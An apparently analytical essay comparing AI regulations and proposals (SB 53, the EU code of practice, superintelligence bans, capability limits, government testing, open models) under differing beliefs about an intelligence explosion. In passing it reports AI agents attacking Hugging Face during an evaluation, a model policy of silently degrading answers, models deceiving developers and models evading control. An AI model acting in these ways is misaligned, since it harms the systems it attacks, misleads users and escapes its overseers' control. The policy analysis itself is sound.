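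The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
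- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Superintelligence and self-improvement don't appear in this definition. The threshold of 50 people is also far below the mass deaths that people usually mean by an AI catastrophe. But the harm has to come from a single incident, so the definition leaves out gradual disempowerment.

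The largest developers have to publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. They also have to send the office a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months.

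Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely has good reason to support this if they accept that capable models can help criminals or act dangerously without supervision. The law adds little burden for the companies, since the leading ones had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Someone who expects an explosion should also support it, because the explosion would probably begin with AI that a company uses internally. But they should find it too slow and too secret, because three months is almost as long as METR's time horizons now take to double, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

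Both concerns are reasons to broaden the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count too, but not in an evaluation designed to provoke the deception. A company might therefore not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, even though these are the cases people need to learn from before anyone gets hurt.

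The law is also hard to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that compliance will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Independent audits are one of the few measures that both the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly support.

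The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also concentrates on particular harms. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the part on safety and security. Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

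One provision of the code would be especially useful if an intelligence explosion were coming. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. If the expected dates kept moving closer, the regulator would have an early sign that progress was speeding up. A regulator who doubted that an explosion would ever happen could still use the estimates to prepare for better hacking tools.

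California and the EU both include loss of control, the risk most closely associated with superintelligence. The term is broad enough to cover very different fears. In a sample safety framework, METR (2025) describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That could mean an agent that ignores a stop order for an hour, or one that takes over the world. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that policymakers have to act without a shared, practical understanding of the term. The vagueness may have made it easier to pass laws, but it will make it harder to decide whether a particular failure counts.

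### Proposals that target superintelligence

Other proposals make sense only if superintelligence is possible. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI.

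People who think superintelligence is impossible would lose nothing if a government banned it, just as nobody would lose anything from a ban on perpetual motion machines. They would object to the other two parts of the bill, which restrict systems that companies can build. Those restrictions fall under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

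In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The case for this ban depends more directly than the case for the original bill on an intelligence explosion being likely, because the ban would stop the process that leads to one. If an explosion is unlikely, the ban would mostly hold back useful research, though it might still help keep misaligned models from influencing their successors. The ban's scope would also be hard to define, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

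Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more flexible proposal on November 30, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This could help even without an intelligence explosion. If AI surpassed people gradually over 20 years, each limit would still give researchers a chance to check for the hidden aims that Carlsmith fears. Someone who expects neither superintelligence nor a gradual loss of control would have much less reason to support the proposal, except as a way to make companies prove that their safeguards work.

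If an intelligence explosion is likely, how the laboratories measure ability matters a great deal. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, and a better model has a lower score. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic criticized this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also includes an offer to collaborate with OpenAI. Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

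The last objection is the most serious for anyone who fears an intelligence explosion. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models kept getting better at AI research. Testing research skills directly would help, but METR's experience suggests that the most important ones, such as choosing good experiments, are the hardest to test.

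Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues for restricting what AI systems can do and which dangerous information they can reach, rather than how intelligent they are. For example, a critical action could require approval from two people with physical keys. He argues that if takeoff is fast, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and if it is slow enough to allow that, other controls also have time to work.

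The first half of the dilemma is unfair to Altman and Brockman, because their limits would apply before a company built the next system. Luuk says that containment must be ready in advance, and a limit on intelligence can be ready in advance too. His recommendations are still sensible whether or not an explosion is coming, since keys and separate approvals also stop ordinary criminals and careless employees. He acknowledges that they work least well where everything happens in software. That is a large gap, because hacking and AI research are both mostly digital.

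In a smaller case, a company acted on the premise of an intelligence explosion without persuading others of it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with certain requests without telling users, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The software developer Willison (2026) objected that the justification, which involved recursive self-improvement, still felt "pretty science-fiction" and that the model would silently corrupt its answers. Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. Refusing openly might have annoyed the same people, but they would have known which answers they could trust.

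### Testing before release

Government testing appeals to both groups. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Testers could use that time to check whether a model helps people make weapons or break into computers, which is a concern even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely. They could also address concerns about an explosion by measuring how much AI research the model can do and whether it tries to deceive its testers.

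Testing just before release suits the first purpose better. Criminals can't use a company's new model before its release unless they steal it, but the model may spend months before then helping to build its successor. People who worry about an explosion should therefore want testing to begin when a company first uses a model for its own research. People who don't expect an explosion also have a reason to want this, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a test just before release could not have prevented that.

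Testing can also turn into control over who gets AI. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how this happened within weeks. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on July 1. Narayanan and Kapoor support government testing but oppose licensing, so they would need clear rules about what officials may do when a model does badly on a test.

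### Where the policies conflict

The same measure can look quite different depending on whether an explosion is coming:

| Measure | If an explosion is unlikely | If an explosion is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection | Worth having | Worth having, but the reports must come faster |
| Protecting unreleased models from theft | Useful against criminals and spies | More urgent, because a thief could start a second explosion |
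| Government testing | Useful before release | Must also cover models in internal use |
| Limits on how far AI may exceed people | Useful to those who fear a gradual loss of control | Useful if the yardstick captures skill at AI research |
| Open models | Help competition, defenders and outside research, but also attackers | Much harder to justify |
| A ban on AI that builds better AI | Mostly a cost | Has its strongest case |

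The conflict is sharpest over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage open models because they spread power and let outsiders study the technology. They concede that this might make a superintelligence harder to control and call the tension between the two goals "inescapable". But people can want restrictions without believing in superintelligence. If an open model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, nobody could add a filter to copies people had already downloaded.

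A rough calculation shows how much can depend on the probability of an explosion. Suppose that restricting open models does one unit of harm if no explosion comes, because it weakens competition and outside research, and prevents 20 units of harm if one does. If *p* is the probability of an explosion, the restriction is worthwhile when

20*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above about 5%.

If the restriction would prevent only two units of harm, *p* has to be above a third. So two people who agree that an explosion has a 10% chance could still disagree about whether to restrict open models, because they disagree about how much harm it would prevent.

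Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind because there is no record of similar events or precise model from which to estimate the probability, and because even the direction of a policy's effects may be uncertain. They are right that nobody can estimate these numbers confidently, but a legislator voting on a restriction still has to take some view of them, even if only that the risk is too small to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. Incident reports and audits fit that description well, but the recommendation doesn't settle the dispute about open models, since either restricting or allowing them could do harm if the assumptions behind the choice were wrong.

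Concentration of power causes a similar conflict. If superintelligence is near, it may seem safer to have three closely watched laboratories than 300. If the main danger is that governments and companies will use AI against people, those three laboratories and whoever watches them are part of the danger. People who fear both might accept a small number of laboratories only if courts, legislatures and independent auditors could check on the officials overseeing them as well as on the companies.

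Whether someone expects an intelligence explosion doesn't fully determine whether they should support a pause. A pause would give defenders time to fix software, but hackers would still have existing AI models, and better tools for defense would be delayed. Somebody who mainly fears cyberattacks could reasonably oppose it. Somebody who expects an explosion could too, if they thought only the careful laboratories would stop. In many of Bostrom's recent models, the best time to pause comes after AGI, so even a person who takes superintelligence very seriously might not want to pause yet.

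Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that policymakers cautiously encourage open models for now and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. This approach is reasonable for decisions that a government can reverse. A government can drop a reporting rule or end a pause, though companies that profit from a restriction may lobby to keep it. But it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, so it would have to change course before anyone released an open model that was too dangerous to share.
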